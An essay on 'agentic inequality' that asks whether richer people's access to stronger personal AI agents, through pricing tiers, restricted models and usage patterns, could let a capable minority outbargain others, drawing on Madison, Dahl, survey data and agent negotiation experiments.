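# When wealth and the capability of personal AI agents coincide

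## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person, for example by searching, buying, negotiating or organizing. The person or organization an agent acts for is called its principal. Lawyers and brokers have long done this kind of work for people who could pay them. Software can now do a growing share of it at a price many more people can afford. Whether that narrows or widens the gap between rich and poor depends a good deal on who gets the better agents.

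Suppose a tenant will pay up to $1,600 a month for a flat, and the landlord would rather leave it empty than accept less than $1,350. Any rent in between leaves both better off than no lease, so they have to settle where in that $250 range the rent will fall. Each uses an AI agent to negotiate. The tenant's is free, checks a few listings and makes an offer. The landlord owns forty flats and pays for a more capable agent, which has the terms of recent leases in the neighbourhood, tests thousands of possible replies before sending one, and runs all forty negotiations at once. If it gets $100 a month more from each tenant than an evenly matched agent would, the landlord gains $48,000 a year and each tenant loses $1,200, probably without ever finding out.

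The figures are invented, but the set-up is plausible. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) expect that agents will soon search, negotiate and make purchases for their principals across much of their online lives. They are hopeful that help now enjoyed mainly by wealthy people could reach ordinary users, whose agents could challenge unfair charges or find others with the same complaint. In the Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier hopes that agents on demand could free politics and economics from situations in which one side gains only what another loses. On this view, the lease is notable because the tenant has a negotiator at all.

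In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) take both possibilities seriously. They use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in power and outcomes that arise from unequal access to AI agents and from differences in the agents' quality and number. They think agents differ from earlier technology in two ways: a person can set many agents to work at once, which is closer to directing a workforce than to using a better tool, and agents compete directly with one another.

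The pessimistic argument is that if richer people have better agents, or more of them, then wealth and agent capability divide people along one line instead of two. The favoured side is a capable minority, the small share of principals whose agents are much more capable than everyone else's. That minority might outbargain and out-organize the rest despite people's crosscutting interests, which are the traditional reason for thinking that no one group can dominate a large society.

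### Madison's remedy for faction

James Madison gave the best-known version of that reason in *The Federalist 10* (1787), which argued for the new US Constitution. He defined a faction as a number of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who share a passion or interest that runs against the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. He thought a government could remove the causes of faction only by abolishing liberty, which would be worse than faction itself, or by giving everyone the same opinions and interests, which is impossible. People divide over religion, over leaders and, when they lack a serious cause, over trifles. But "the most common and durable source of factions", he wrote, was the unequal distribution of property, which sets creditors against debtors and leads landowners, manufacturers, merchants and financiers to want different laws.

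Madison therefore looked for ways to control the effects of faction. A minority faction didn't worry him greatly, since the majority can outvote it, though it may obstruct the government and cause turmoil in society. A majority faction wins the votes, and he saw only two ways to restrain it. Either most people must never come to share the oppressive motive, or those who share it must be unable to act on it together. A large republic helps with both. It includes more parties and interests, so a majority is less likely to share one motive. If a majority does share one, its members are scattered and have trouble discovering how strong they are. If they know their purpose is unjust, they also trust each other less as the number of people they need grows.

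Carey (1995), in *Madison's Theory of the Republic*, points out that little of this rests on institutions. Madison relies on the size of the country and the variety of its interests to stop a factious majority. Apart from representation, his essay includes no institution, such as a court or a veto, for that purpose.

Madison feared oppression by a majority. The "wicked" projects he had in mind included an abolition of debts and an equal division of property, which the poor might impose on the rich. The argument about personal agents reverses his case, because the danger comes from a small, well-off group. Voting is still a serious answer to such a group where a vote can be held, but nobody votes on the rent in a private lease or on what an insurer pays out on a claim.

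His safeguard against concerted action is also less secure than it was, because it depended on distance, distrust and people not knowing who else agreed with them. An agent that can find like-minded people, compare their situations and draft an agreement overnight would greatly reduce these obstacles for whoever has one. If everybody had equally good agents, majorities of every sort, including unjust ones, would form more easily. If only a few people had them, those few could organize more easily while the same obstacles still kept the many apart.

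Madison wanted government to limit inequality of wealth, rather than leave it entirely to the balance of factions. Four years later, in the newspaper essay *Parties* (1792), he proposed denying a few people "unnecessary opportunities" to accumulate immoderate riches. He also wanted laws that would quietly bring extreme wealth down towards the middle and raise extreme poverty towards comfort, without violating the rights of property. Having parties check one another was the last of his five remedies, meant for conflicts that nobody could prevent or accommodate. He scorned the idea of increasing inequality to create more interests to set against each other.

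### Divisions that line up and divisions that don't

Political scientists have more exact terms for what Madison described. A cleavage is a lasting division in a society, such as class, religion or region, along which people take sides. Cleavages are reinforcing when they line up, so that the same people oppose each other on issue after issue, and crosscutting when they don't, so that opponents on one issue are often allies on another.

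*The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures* (Selway, 2011) illustrates the difference with two imaginary countries, Saturn and Jupiter. Each has two ethnic groups of equal size, Blue and Green, and two religions of equal size, Alpha and Beta. In Saturn every Blue is an Alpha and every Green is a Beta, so a quarrel about religion is also a quarrel between ethnic groups. In Jupiter half the Blues and half the Greens are Alphas, so the same quarrel divides each ethnic group in half. Selway equates perfect crosscutting with statistical independence, which means that knowing someone's ethnic group doesn't help you predict their religion. The groups needn't be equal in size. The cleavages also crosscut perfectly if a fifth of the Blues and a fifth of the Greens are Alphas.

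A tenant and a landlord are opponents over rent, but they may belong to the same church and both hate a planned motorway behind the building. Each then has some reason to keep the other's goodwill. The hope that crosscutting ties restrain people rests on many small reasons like these.

Agent capability may not be a cleavage. Selway uses the word loosely, for any division from which conflict may arise, and notes that a stricter definition also requires shared attitudes and some organization. A good agent is at first just a resource, like a good lawyer. Agent capability would become part of a cleavage by coinciding with an existing one, and wealth is the obvious candidate.

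For resources, the more useful distinction comes from Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of political power in New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl wanted to know who governs a city where nearly every adult may vote but wealth, knowledge and social position are very unequal. (In 1957 the fifty largest owners, most of them companies, held nearly a third of the city's real property by assessed value.) He thought the answer depended a lot on whether the people ahead in one resource were also ahead in the others. Inequalities are cumulative if they are, and dispersed if different people lead in different resources.

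Before 1840, a tiny group of old families in New Haven had the highest social standing, education and wealth, and held the key positions in church, business and government. Then industrialists took over the wealth and the corporate positions, while the old families kept their standing and their education. Later, politicians from immigrant and working-class backgrounds won office through their popularity with voters, though they had little else. By the 1950s the city was still very unequal, but no single group was ahead in everything.

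Dahl also explained why the pattern matters as well as the amount. If leaders in every field are much alike and agree on what they want, they can pool their resources, and ordinary citizens depend on them for information about the alternatives. If leaders differ and compete for support, citizens hear from more than one side, and each group can counter the others' persuasion or pressure. Stone (2009), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, writes that in Dahl's picture wealth, technical expertise and popularity each favoured a different part of society.

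A personal agent threatens that picture because it lets people buy expertise and many hours of organizing work. Someone who has only money would no longer need to win over the people who have the knowledge or the time.

### How much overlap

Suppose that of 100 people 20 are rich and 20 have strong agents. Everything then depends on how many are both.

| Rich, with a strong agent | Rich only | Strong agent only | Neither | Correlation |
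|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 72 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 1 |

If wealth and agents are unrelated, a fifth of the rich have strong agents, the same share as everyone else, and 4 people are in both groups. The overlap can exceed 4 by at most 16, so with *k* people in both groups the correlation is (*k* − 4)/16. This gives 0 for 4 people, 0.5 for 12 and 1 for all 20. Selway's index of crosscutting is 1 minus Cramér's V, a measure of association that equals the absolute value of the correlation in a two-by-two table. The three rows therefore score 1, 0.5 and 0.

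From row to row, nobody gets richer and the number of strong agents stays the same; only who has the strong agents changes. The number of people who lead in neither resource rises from 64 to 80, and the number with a strong agent but no fortune falls from 16 to zero. Those 16 might have sided with the rest, and they are the example's closest equivalent to Dahl's rival leaders.

Even a correlation of 1 between wealth and agent capability doesn't determine how the 20 divide on everything else. Half of them might be Alphas and half Betas. Wealth and agent capability can divide people in the same way while religion and region divide them differently, and anyone making the pessimistic argument has to show that these other divisions wouldn't help.

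It is hard to decide who belongs in each group, and Dahl's own study shows how the choice can change the measured overlap. To see whether social and economic leaders were the same people, he compared 231 families who had attended the city's debutante balls with 238 leading figures in business and property, and found only 24 people on both lists. In *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, Domhoff defined the groups differently. He counted members of any of three social clubs as upper class, and 319 directors and law partners linked through company boards as the business community. Of those 319, 56 percent belonged to at least one of the clubs.

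Dahl's lists also show how a low correlation can mislead when both groups are tiny. If each family counts as one person, the 24 names on both lists give a correlation of only about 0.1. But in a city of about 160,000 people, the overlap expected by chance is about a third of a name, so chance alone would most likely have put nobody on both lists. Anyone who measures the overlap between wealth and agent capability will face the same choices about whom to count, and should report the result for several cut-offs.

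### Five claims

The pessimistic argument needs all of these to be true:

1. Money buys agent capability, that is, how well a principal's agents achieve set goals, counting their quality, number, speed and access to tools.
2. Stronger agents win more for their principals.
3. Stronger agents help a small group organize.
4. Crosscutting interests do not stop that group.
5. The gap lasts.

No study has yet tested the whole argument. Dahl's and Domhoff's findings concern New Haven in the 1950s, before AI agents existed, so they don't directly test any of the five claims. They only make it plausible that pooled resources are more dangerous than scattered ones. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the whole argument about a one in three chance. But harm could occur even if only some of the claims are true. If money buys better agents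 and better agents win more, poorer people will get worse deals individually, whether or not anyone organizes.

Money does not buy agent capability if agents perform about equally well whatever people pay for them, and if richer people run no more of them. Sharp and colleagues suggest measuring the share of people who use agents at each income level and the gap between free and premium agents on the same tasks, which would settle much of this. They also allow that the benefits of paying more may taper off, so that a cheap agent is good enough for most purposes. In the example of 100 people, the claim fails if the overlap is close to 4.

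An agent that scores better on a set of tasks won't necessarily negotiate a better rent. The direct test, which Sharp and colleagues also propose, is to have agents of different tiers negotiate with one another under controlled conditions. If the principal with the stronger agent gets no better terms than an evenly matched agent would have got, then stronger agents don't win better terms. The claim that they do would also fail in practice if something else determined the terms, such as a legal cap on rents or an equally good flat nearby.

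The claim about organizing has to be tested with evidence from groups. It is wrong if small groups with stronger agents form no faster and hold together no better than groups with ordinary ones, or if easier coordination helps large, scattered groups at least as much as small ones. The second possibility is plausible. The forty tenants have never met, and the landlord has nobody to organize in that building, so agents that find people with a common grievance, as Pattison and colleagues hope they will, might help the tenants more than the landlord.

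Crosscutting interests stop the capable minority if its members repeatedly take opposite sides over religion, region or trade, and those disputes prevent them from acting together where their agents give them an advantage. Surveys that find them disagreeing would not be enough to show this, because people can disagree about religion and still act together on rent. A minority also doesn't have to be united if it can keep everyone else divided, a possibility economists explore in models of divide and rule.

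The claim that the gap lasts is the easiest to misjudge. Free agents may match this year's best within a year, but by then the people who pay will have better ones. A tenant whose agent is twice as good as last year's is no better placed against a landlord whose agent has improved just as much. Falling prices alone would therefore not refute the claim. It is false if ordinary people's agents catch up in direct contests and stay close, or if the lead changes so often that no fixed group keeps it.

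## What money buys in AI agents, and who buys it

The claim that money buys agent capability is the easiest of the five to check, because AI companies publish their prices and some of their test scores. Prices and scores can show what a rich person could buy, but not who buys it or whether it gives the buyer an advantage. Surveys and bank records suggest that most rich people have so far bought very little.

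### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp and colleagues identify three dimensions of agentic inequality: availability, quality and quantity. Availability has two layers. An agent is structurally available to someone if a company offers it where they live, the law allows it and the necessary infrastructure exists. It is accessible if that person can also afford it, operate it and use it in a language they know. OpenAI launched personal agents called dots in September 2026. Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists tasks such as catching an unexpected increase in an internet bill, watching for apartments within a budget, and starting a refund request once the user approves. Constantin's *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (2026) reported that at launch people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK couldn't get a dot even on the expensive Pro plans. In December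 OpenAI opened dots to those countries and to its $20 plan, but not to the free one.

Sharp and colleagues stress that having a model isn't the same as having an agent, which also needs software, called scaffolding, to plan, use tools and complete tasks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers chat, web search and memory on its free plan. Users need a paid plan to hand off a task, schedule one for later or let Claude work in the Chrome browser. Much of what the first $20 a month buys is therefore the ability to have Claude carry out tasks as well as give advice.

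Quality varies along five axes, and money affects some more than others. Core intelligence, which covers knowledge, reasoning and planning, depends largely on the underlying model, and companies usually charge more for more capable models. Users can also pay for speed. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page about its most capable generally available model, describes a fast mode that runs the model up to two and a half times as fast for twice the price. Reliability means consistency across tasks, and users can improve it by paying for checks and second attempts, or for more dependable access to the service. Anthropic, for example, gives subscribers who pay $100 a month or more priority when traffic is high.

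Tool use is an agent's ability to work with outside systems, such as databases, live prices and other companies' software. The landlord's agent in the invented lease had the terms of recent leases in the neighbourhood, and whoever holds such data can charge for it. Disposition is an agent's behavioural tendencies, such as aggressiveness, which may help in a negotiation and hurt in customer service. Money probably matters least for disposition, because any principal can tell an agent to be tougher, though people differ in machine fluency, their skill at giving such instructions. Sharp and colleagues expect core intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, because an agent needs intelligence to do complex, valuable tasks and tools to act rather than only advise.

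Extra agents are worth more when each has a separate task. A landlord with forty flats has forty leases to negotiate, and the fortieth agent is worth about as much as the first because it deals with a different tenant. A tenant with forty agents would still have only one lease to negotiate. Wealth provides both the agents and work for them to do, so giving everyone the same number of agents wouldn't remove the landlord's advantage.

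### Many agents on one task

She could put all forty on her one lease. Suppose each agent has a one in five chance of finding a winning argument, and she can recognize one when she sees it. Ten independent attempts would produce at least one about 89% of the time, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Extra inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model, helps a single agent in much the same way, by letting it try several lines of reasoning, check them and drop the bad ones. Sharp and colleagues cite earlier research in which performance improved as the number of agents grew, with larger gains on harder tasks.

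But the attempts are rarely independent. Copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, so if one copy misses an argument, the others probably will too.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) put this mathematically in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. However many agents there are, they can't supply more information than it takes to remove the initial uncertainty about the right answer. How close they come to that limit depends on the number of effective channels, *K*, meaning separate sources of relevant information among the agents' outputs. Two agents that reason in nearly the same way count as one channel. If each new channel has a probability *α* of uncovering evidence that the earlier ones missed, the remaining uncertainty is at most (1 − *α*)ᴷ of the original. With *α* at 0.5, two channels leave at most a quarter of it and five leave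 at most about 3%. Sixteen near-copies that amount to two channels therefore come with a much weaker guarantee than five agents that each provide a separate channel.

They also ran experiments on seven benchmarks with small open-weight models, which anyone may download. On ARC, a set of school science questions, a single agent scored 77.8%. Sixteen agents with the same persona, voting on the answer, scored 84.9%, and four agents with different personas scored 85.7%. Across their tests, two agents that differed in model, instructions or tools could match or beat sixteen identical ones.

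Open-ended work seems to have the same problem. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures roughly how many distinct ideas groups of agents propose. The score per agent was 1.03 in groups of three and 0.47 in groups of seven. That works out to about 3.1 distinct ideas for three agents and 3.3 for seven, so the four extra agents added almost no distinct ideas.

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rises with the number of agents and then falls, as they repeat one another or bring in conflicting reasoning. On abstract algebra and formal logic, one older model's accuracy dropped by about 27% between one agent and eight. Token use also grows with the square of the number of agents. Companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text, so doubling the team quadruples the bill. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*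 (2026) gives a way to predict whether a larger team is worth paying for. A user runs a small pilot and estimates an exponent, *β*, from the results. A value near zero means there is a hard ceiling on what more agents can add, while a clearly positive value means they still add independent evidence.

Most of these detailed results come from older or smaller models, often answering exam questions. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand, on engineering work that lasts for days. The ceiling for identical agents applies to someone who buys a hundred copies of one negotiator for one negotiation, but not necessarily to subagents with separate parts of a job, because they needn't duplicate one another. Variety can also be cheap. A tenant who asks the free versions of three companies' models about her lease may get more from them than from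 many copies of one model.

### What twice the price buys

A better model can cost developers twice as much to use. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40.

A useful measure of what the extra money buys is the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, which *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agents scored below 3%. In November 2026 Anthropic published these scores:

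| Model | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |

Suppose either Claude model would read a million tokens and write 200,000 for one such project. Opus would cost $8, half for input and half for output. Fable would cost $16 but succeed about twice as often. Dividing cost by the chance of success therefore gives nearly the same cost per successful project, about $38 for Opus and $39 for Fable.

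The same $16 would pay for two attempts by Opus. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.787², or 38%, which is close to Fable's 41%. But if Opus always fails on the same projects, the chance stays at 21%. The actual chance is probably between the two. The buyer must also be able to tell which result is good, and people without much expertise, who most need an agent, will often find that hard.

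Opus's tokens cost half as much as Fable's, but Opus can still cost more per task because it can use more of them. Franzen reports that on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of programming work, Fable cost $6.72 per task at its "High" effort setting, while Opus cost $12.82 at its maximum setting for nearly the same score. At its own maximum setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at a cheaper setting. So someone with a lot of money to spend on inference compute can easily waste it.

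A higher price does not always mean a better model. Fable 5.1 costs $10 and $50 per million tokens, more than either of the newer models, but it did worse than Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 also depends heavily on the task. Fable scored 89.3% and Opus 87.2% on a test of operating a computer, while Opus came out slightly ahead in one head-to-head ranking of knowledge work. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus for most everyday coding and knowledge work. A buyer can also have a cheaper model do the work and call Fable for advice only when it gets stuck. All this fits the suggestion by Sharp and colleagues that the benefits of paying more may taper off.

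None of these scores compares a free agent with a premium one. Anthropic's free plan includes the smaller models Sonnet and Haiku but not Opus or Fable, and the company's comparison of Fable 5.2 with other models omits Sonnet and Haiku. The gap between the agents a poor person can use for free and those a rich person can buy may therefore be wider than the gap between Opus and Fable.

### From free to $500 a month

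Most individuals don't pay by the token. They take a monthly plan or use a free one. The ladder of plans is fairly similar at the two companies up to $200:

| Price per month | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Limited use, no dots | Limited use, smaller models, no scheduled tasks |
| About $20 | Plus: dots | Pro: Opus included, Fable for an extra charge |
| $100 | Pro 100: about 5 times the usage of Plus | Max: 5 times the usage of Pro, Fable included, priority at busy times |
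| $200 | Pro 200: more usage than Pro 100 | Ultra: 10 times the weekly usage of Pro |
| $500 | Pro 500: the most usage and the fastest speed | No individual plan at this price |

The prices come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) and, for the cheaper plans, CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. OpenAI also sells an $8 plan between its free plan and Plus.

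Claude's usage allowances grow roughly in proportion to price, so heavy users get little discount. Faster speeds and the best models are available only above certain prices. Fable is included starting at $100. OpenAI's fastest mode, Ultrafast, comes only with the $500 plan, and at launch subscribers to the cheaper Pro plans couldn't unlock it by buying extra credits. Constantin reports that OpenAI also halved the usage that $200 buys when it introduced the $500 plan.

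A $200 monthly plan costs $2,400 a year, which is nearly a tenth of a $25,000 income but only 1% of a $240,000 one. The limits of cheaper plans can affect middle-class people too. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) describes himself as middle-class and says he pays $20 a month for ChatGPT. When he uses up his allowance, he has to wait hours or even days, and he can't really afford $100 a month for five times as much. He worries about what will happen to people with less money if agents come to manage everyone's finances and argue with the government over their benefits. Sharp and colleagues also worry that people with few alternatives will depend on their agents most, and so suffer most when the service is poor or stops.

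Meta plans to charge differently. In August 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised free versions for billions of people. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he writes that those who want more compute will pay through a "dynamic auction mechanism". He argues that the auction will give everyone the lowest possible price and direct compute to "whatever people collectively find most valuable".

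An auction measures value by what people will pay, which depends on how much money they have. In the invented lease, a higher rent costs the tenant exactly what the landlord gains. A tenant who expected extra compute to settle the rent might sensibly bid as much as the landlord. But many tenants couldn't spare the cash or wouldn't know what the compute was worth to them. If both sides did bid, they would drive up the price of competing over the rent, and only one of them could win.

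The auction could also help poorer people, because prices should fall when demand is low, and an agent looking for cheaper car insurance can work at three in the morning. Much depends on the auction's rules, which PPC Land noted that Zuckerberg didn't specify. It also pointed out that he compares access for a few with access for all, but doesn't discuss broad but unequal access. If Meta lets paying users outbid everyone for its best capacity at busy times, free users will have weaker or slower agents just when many people need them. Guaranteeing free users a share of that capacity would prevent this.

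### Access that money can't buy

AI companies don't offer every model to every paying customer. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 and gave it first to selected cybersecurity defenders. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* describes a hierarchy that runs from free, paid and power users to people with previews and, at the top, insiders who test what others can only read about. OpenAI's Sol model, for instance, began as a restricted preview for trusted partners and selected organizations. Employees of an AI laboratory may use a model before anyone outside does.

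This kind of access follows wealth only in part. The organizations that pass vetting are probably richer than average, and laboratory staff are generally well paid. But a retired millionaire can't simply buy Mythos, while a modestly paid security analyst at a hospital might use it every day. The analyst uses it on behalf of the hospital, which is the principal, so this access doesn't help her in a dispute with her own landlord.

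Mythos probably wouldn't help much more than Fable with a lease. Its main advantage is that it can do security and biology work that Fable's safeguards block or limit. Anthropic published scores for both models on only one general test, a set of scientific research tasks, where Mythos got 75.3% and Fable 74.6%.

Early access to a model that is stronger across the board would be worth more, but it usually lasts only until general release, as it did with Sol. Mythos has stayed restricted for longer. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in September, and the company did the same with Mythos 5.2 in November. Governments can also make a model unavailable at any price. US export controls took Fable offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June 2026.

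### Who uses AI and who pays for it

The best recent figures on income and particular services come from Epoch AI, a research organization, and the polling company Ipsos. They surveyed 5,069 US adults in three waves in March and April 2026 and asked which AI services people had used in the past week. Epoch AI dropped 43 responses as clearly invalid because those people reported using or subscribing to "Clarity AI", which doesn't exist. The table shows the household incomes of each service's weekly users:

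| Service | Weekly users in the survey | Under $50,000 | $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 201 | 6% | 80% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 590 | 15% | 64% |
| ChatGPT | 1,611 | 17% | 60% |
| Grok | 221 | 22% | 56% |
| Google Gemini | 1,105 | 20% | 56% |
| Meta AI | 359 | 32% | 37% |
| *All US adults* | | 24% | 50% |

Half of all adults live in households with incomes of $100,000 or more, so these shares imply that richer adults are about four times as likely as the rest to use Claude in a given week, one and a half times as likely to use ChatGPT, and only a little more than half as likely to use Meta AI. The Claude sample is small, but even at the lower end of Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval, where 75% of Claude users live in these households, richer adults are three times as likely to use it.

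This is the clearest sign that different income groups may end up with different agents, but it falls well short of proof. The survey doesn't distinguish people who asked free Claude a single question from people on a $200 plan, or people who chose Claude themselves from people who use it because their employer does.

Use of any kind of AI rises more gently with income. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* summarizes a Census Bureau survey from June 2025, which the Bureau released in April 2026. Among households with incomes under $25,000, 40.2% had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 76.7% of those with incomes of $150,000 or more. One person's use counted for the whole household, which exaggerates the difference if richer households have more members. The data are also old for a subject that changes so quickly. The survey also asked about a use close to what a personal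 agent does, and 4.5% said their household had used AI instead of hiring a human. USAFacts puts this at 12 million people.

Far fewer people pay for AI than use it. Bowley and Wadford (2026), in *Not quite mAInstream*, found that about 3% of Bank of America's customer households paid for AI in early 2026. Households with incomes above $125,000 and younger generations made up the largest share of these households. Median spending grew fastest in February among households earning $75,000 to $125,000, so paying for AI may be spreading down the income scale. CBS News reported in May 2026 that PNC, another bank, estimated that about 2% of US households paid for AI, up roughly 155% in a year. Many of these households were upper-income, and the vast majority paid $20 a month.

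Both banks probably miss many paying households. The US has about 130 million households, so 3% is roughly 4 million. Axios reports more than 50 million paying ChatGPT subscribers worldwide by July. The bank figures are too low unless fewer than one in ten of those subscribers is American. Banks may not recognize app store payments as payments for AI, and household bank records don't include what employers pay. But even if the true share is three times as high, more than 90% of US households pay nothing for AI.

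For most people who don't pay for AI, the price is probably not the main obstacle. PNC found that 5% of US households spend money on sports betting apps, more than twice as many as pay for AI, and about a quarter of consumers pay for streaming. Many people who could afford $20 a month evidently don't think AI is worth it yet. That could change quickly if agents start saving people a lot of money, and then the price would matter more.

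Because so few people pay for AI agents, the correlation between wealth and having a paid agent is also low. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 adults pay for AI, and that 500 of the 1,000 live in households with $100,000 or more. If payers are as well off as Claude's users, 24 of the 30 come from the richer half. Richer people are then four times as likely to pay, but the correlation is only about 0.11. Even if all 30 came from the richer half, it would be only about 0.18, because 470 of the 500 richer people wouldn't be paying. The group of payers is tiny, like Dahl's lists of New Haven's leaders, so the ratio deserves as much attention as the correlation. Even so, the capable minority is clearly at most a small part of the rich so far. Counting only plans at $100 a month or more would make that minority smaller still, and perhaps richer.

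There are fewer figures for agents than for AI in general. In September 2026, OpenAI counted over 35 million weekly users of Work and Codex, its tools for delegating office work and programming. That is about 3% of the 1.2 billion people who used ChatGPT each week, according to Constantin. OpenAI gave no breakdown by income. Dots had been on the $20 plan for only three days by December 5, too short for any survey. Sharp and colleagues want a measure of the rate at which people at each income level use agents, but none seems to exist yet.

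Researchers would also need data on how heavily people use their agents. A "weekly user" could be someone who asks for a recipe or someone whose agents work all night. User counts understate the gap in agent capability if richer people delegate much more, and overstate it if they pay for plans they hardly use.

All these surveys and payment records also sort people by income, while the pessimistic argument is about wealth. They put a retired couple with a paid-off house, $2 million in savings and a $45,000 pension in the poorer half of adults, and a young lawyer with a $150,000 salary and large student debts in the richer half. If young professionals are the most eager users, as the Bank of America data weakly suggest, agent use may currently track income more closely than wealth.

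The largest gap in the data is probably access that companies pay for. In the Census survey, 66.7% of employed people reported AI use in their household, compared with 44.1% of unemployed people, and some of the employed group's use presumably comes with the job. Household payment records won't show an agent that an employer pays for and an employee also uses for private business. More important for bargaining, a landlord with forty flats can pay for agents through a company. Household data would then miss the agents that tenants deal with, even though the rent adds to the landlord's own wealth.

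## What stronger agents win in negotiations

An agent can get its principal a better deal by enlarging the surplus, which is the total gain from a deal compared with no deal, or by taking a larger share of a fixed surplus. Only the second makes the other side worse off. If rich people's agents mostly enlarged the surplus, the people who dealt with them might benefit too, and the pessimistic argument would be much weaker.

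### Enlarging the surplus and taking more of it

In the invented lease, the tenant would pay up to $1,600 a month and the landlord would accept $1,350, so the surplus is $250. At a rent of $1,475, each gains $125. An agent that pushes the rent up to $1,525 gives the landlord another $50 at the tenant's expense. But suppose one agent finds out that the landlord hates empty flats and would value a two-year lease at an extra $60 a month, while the longer commitment would cost the tenant only $20. The surplus rises to $290, and a rent of $1,435 gives each side $145.

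*PieArena* (2026), a set of realistic negotiation exercises for language models, defines creating and claiming value exactly. Party *i* values the terms of a deal at *uᵢ* and has an outside option worth *bᵢ*, which is what it gets if the negotiation fails. Its surplus is *sᵢ* = *uᵢ* − *bᵢ*, and the total surplus is *P* = *s₁* + *s₂*. Creating value means raising *P*, and claiming value means raising one's share, *sᵢ*/*P*. When price is the only issue, *P* is more or less fixed and claiming is nearly all an agent can do. A smaller share can still be a better deal if *P* has grown. The tenant would get less than half of the original $250 only if her share of the $290 fell below 43%.

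People often miss gains like the two-year lease because finding them requires information that each side has reasons to hide. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which exchanging information raised joint gains, while tactics aimed only at a bigger share tended to lower them. In its own experiment, 344 people bargained over the sale of a web domain, and outcomes improved when a language model acted as a trusted intermediary. A personal agent works for one side, so the other side has less reason to confide in it than in an intermediary.

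The following experiments bear on the second of the five claims, that stronger agents win more for their principals. In all of them, researchers assigned the agents, so none can show that richer people get the better ones.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the most realistic experiment so far, a week-long market in which AI agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each employee got a budget of $100. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's chat system, without asking anyone for approval.

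Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented instead by Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Only one market was real, meaning that people later met to exchange the goods. It was one of the all-Opus markets, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which market was real, and that the models had differed, only after completing a survey.

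Opus users closed 2.07 more deals on average than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the mean price, which was $20.05. In the most striking case, with the same seller and buyer, a broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

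If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects almost cancel out. The seller's switch raises the expected price by $2.68 and the buyer's lowers it by $2.45, a net increase of just $0.23. The better price is therefore a positional advantage, meaning that it depends on how capable one's agent is relative to others, not in absolute terms.

The extra deals look more like created value, since both parties to a voluntary deal presumably prefer it to no deal. But the agents were competing for the same goods and buyers, so Opus may have closed some deals that Haiku would otherwise have got. The four markets produced 782 deals in total, so the three that weren't real averaged about 199. Unless the second all-Opus market produced more than 224, the two mixed markets averaged at least as many deals as the real one. There is no clear sign that Haiku's presence reduced total trade.

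Several differences were too small to distinguish from chance. An item was about seven percentage points more likely to sell if Opus offered it, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Opus users rated their satisfaction with their deals 0.217 points higher on a seven-point scale, but this could easily have been chance. People who told their agents to bargain hard didn't sell more or buy more cheaply. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had asked for about $26 more to begin with, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for that.

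The price estimates may overstate how much better Opus haggled. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose whom to deal with, and Opus may have been better at finding promising buyers and sellers. This hardly matters to the principal, because finding a keen buyer is also worth money.

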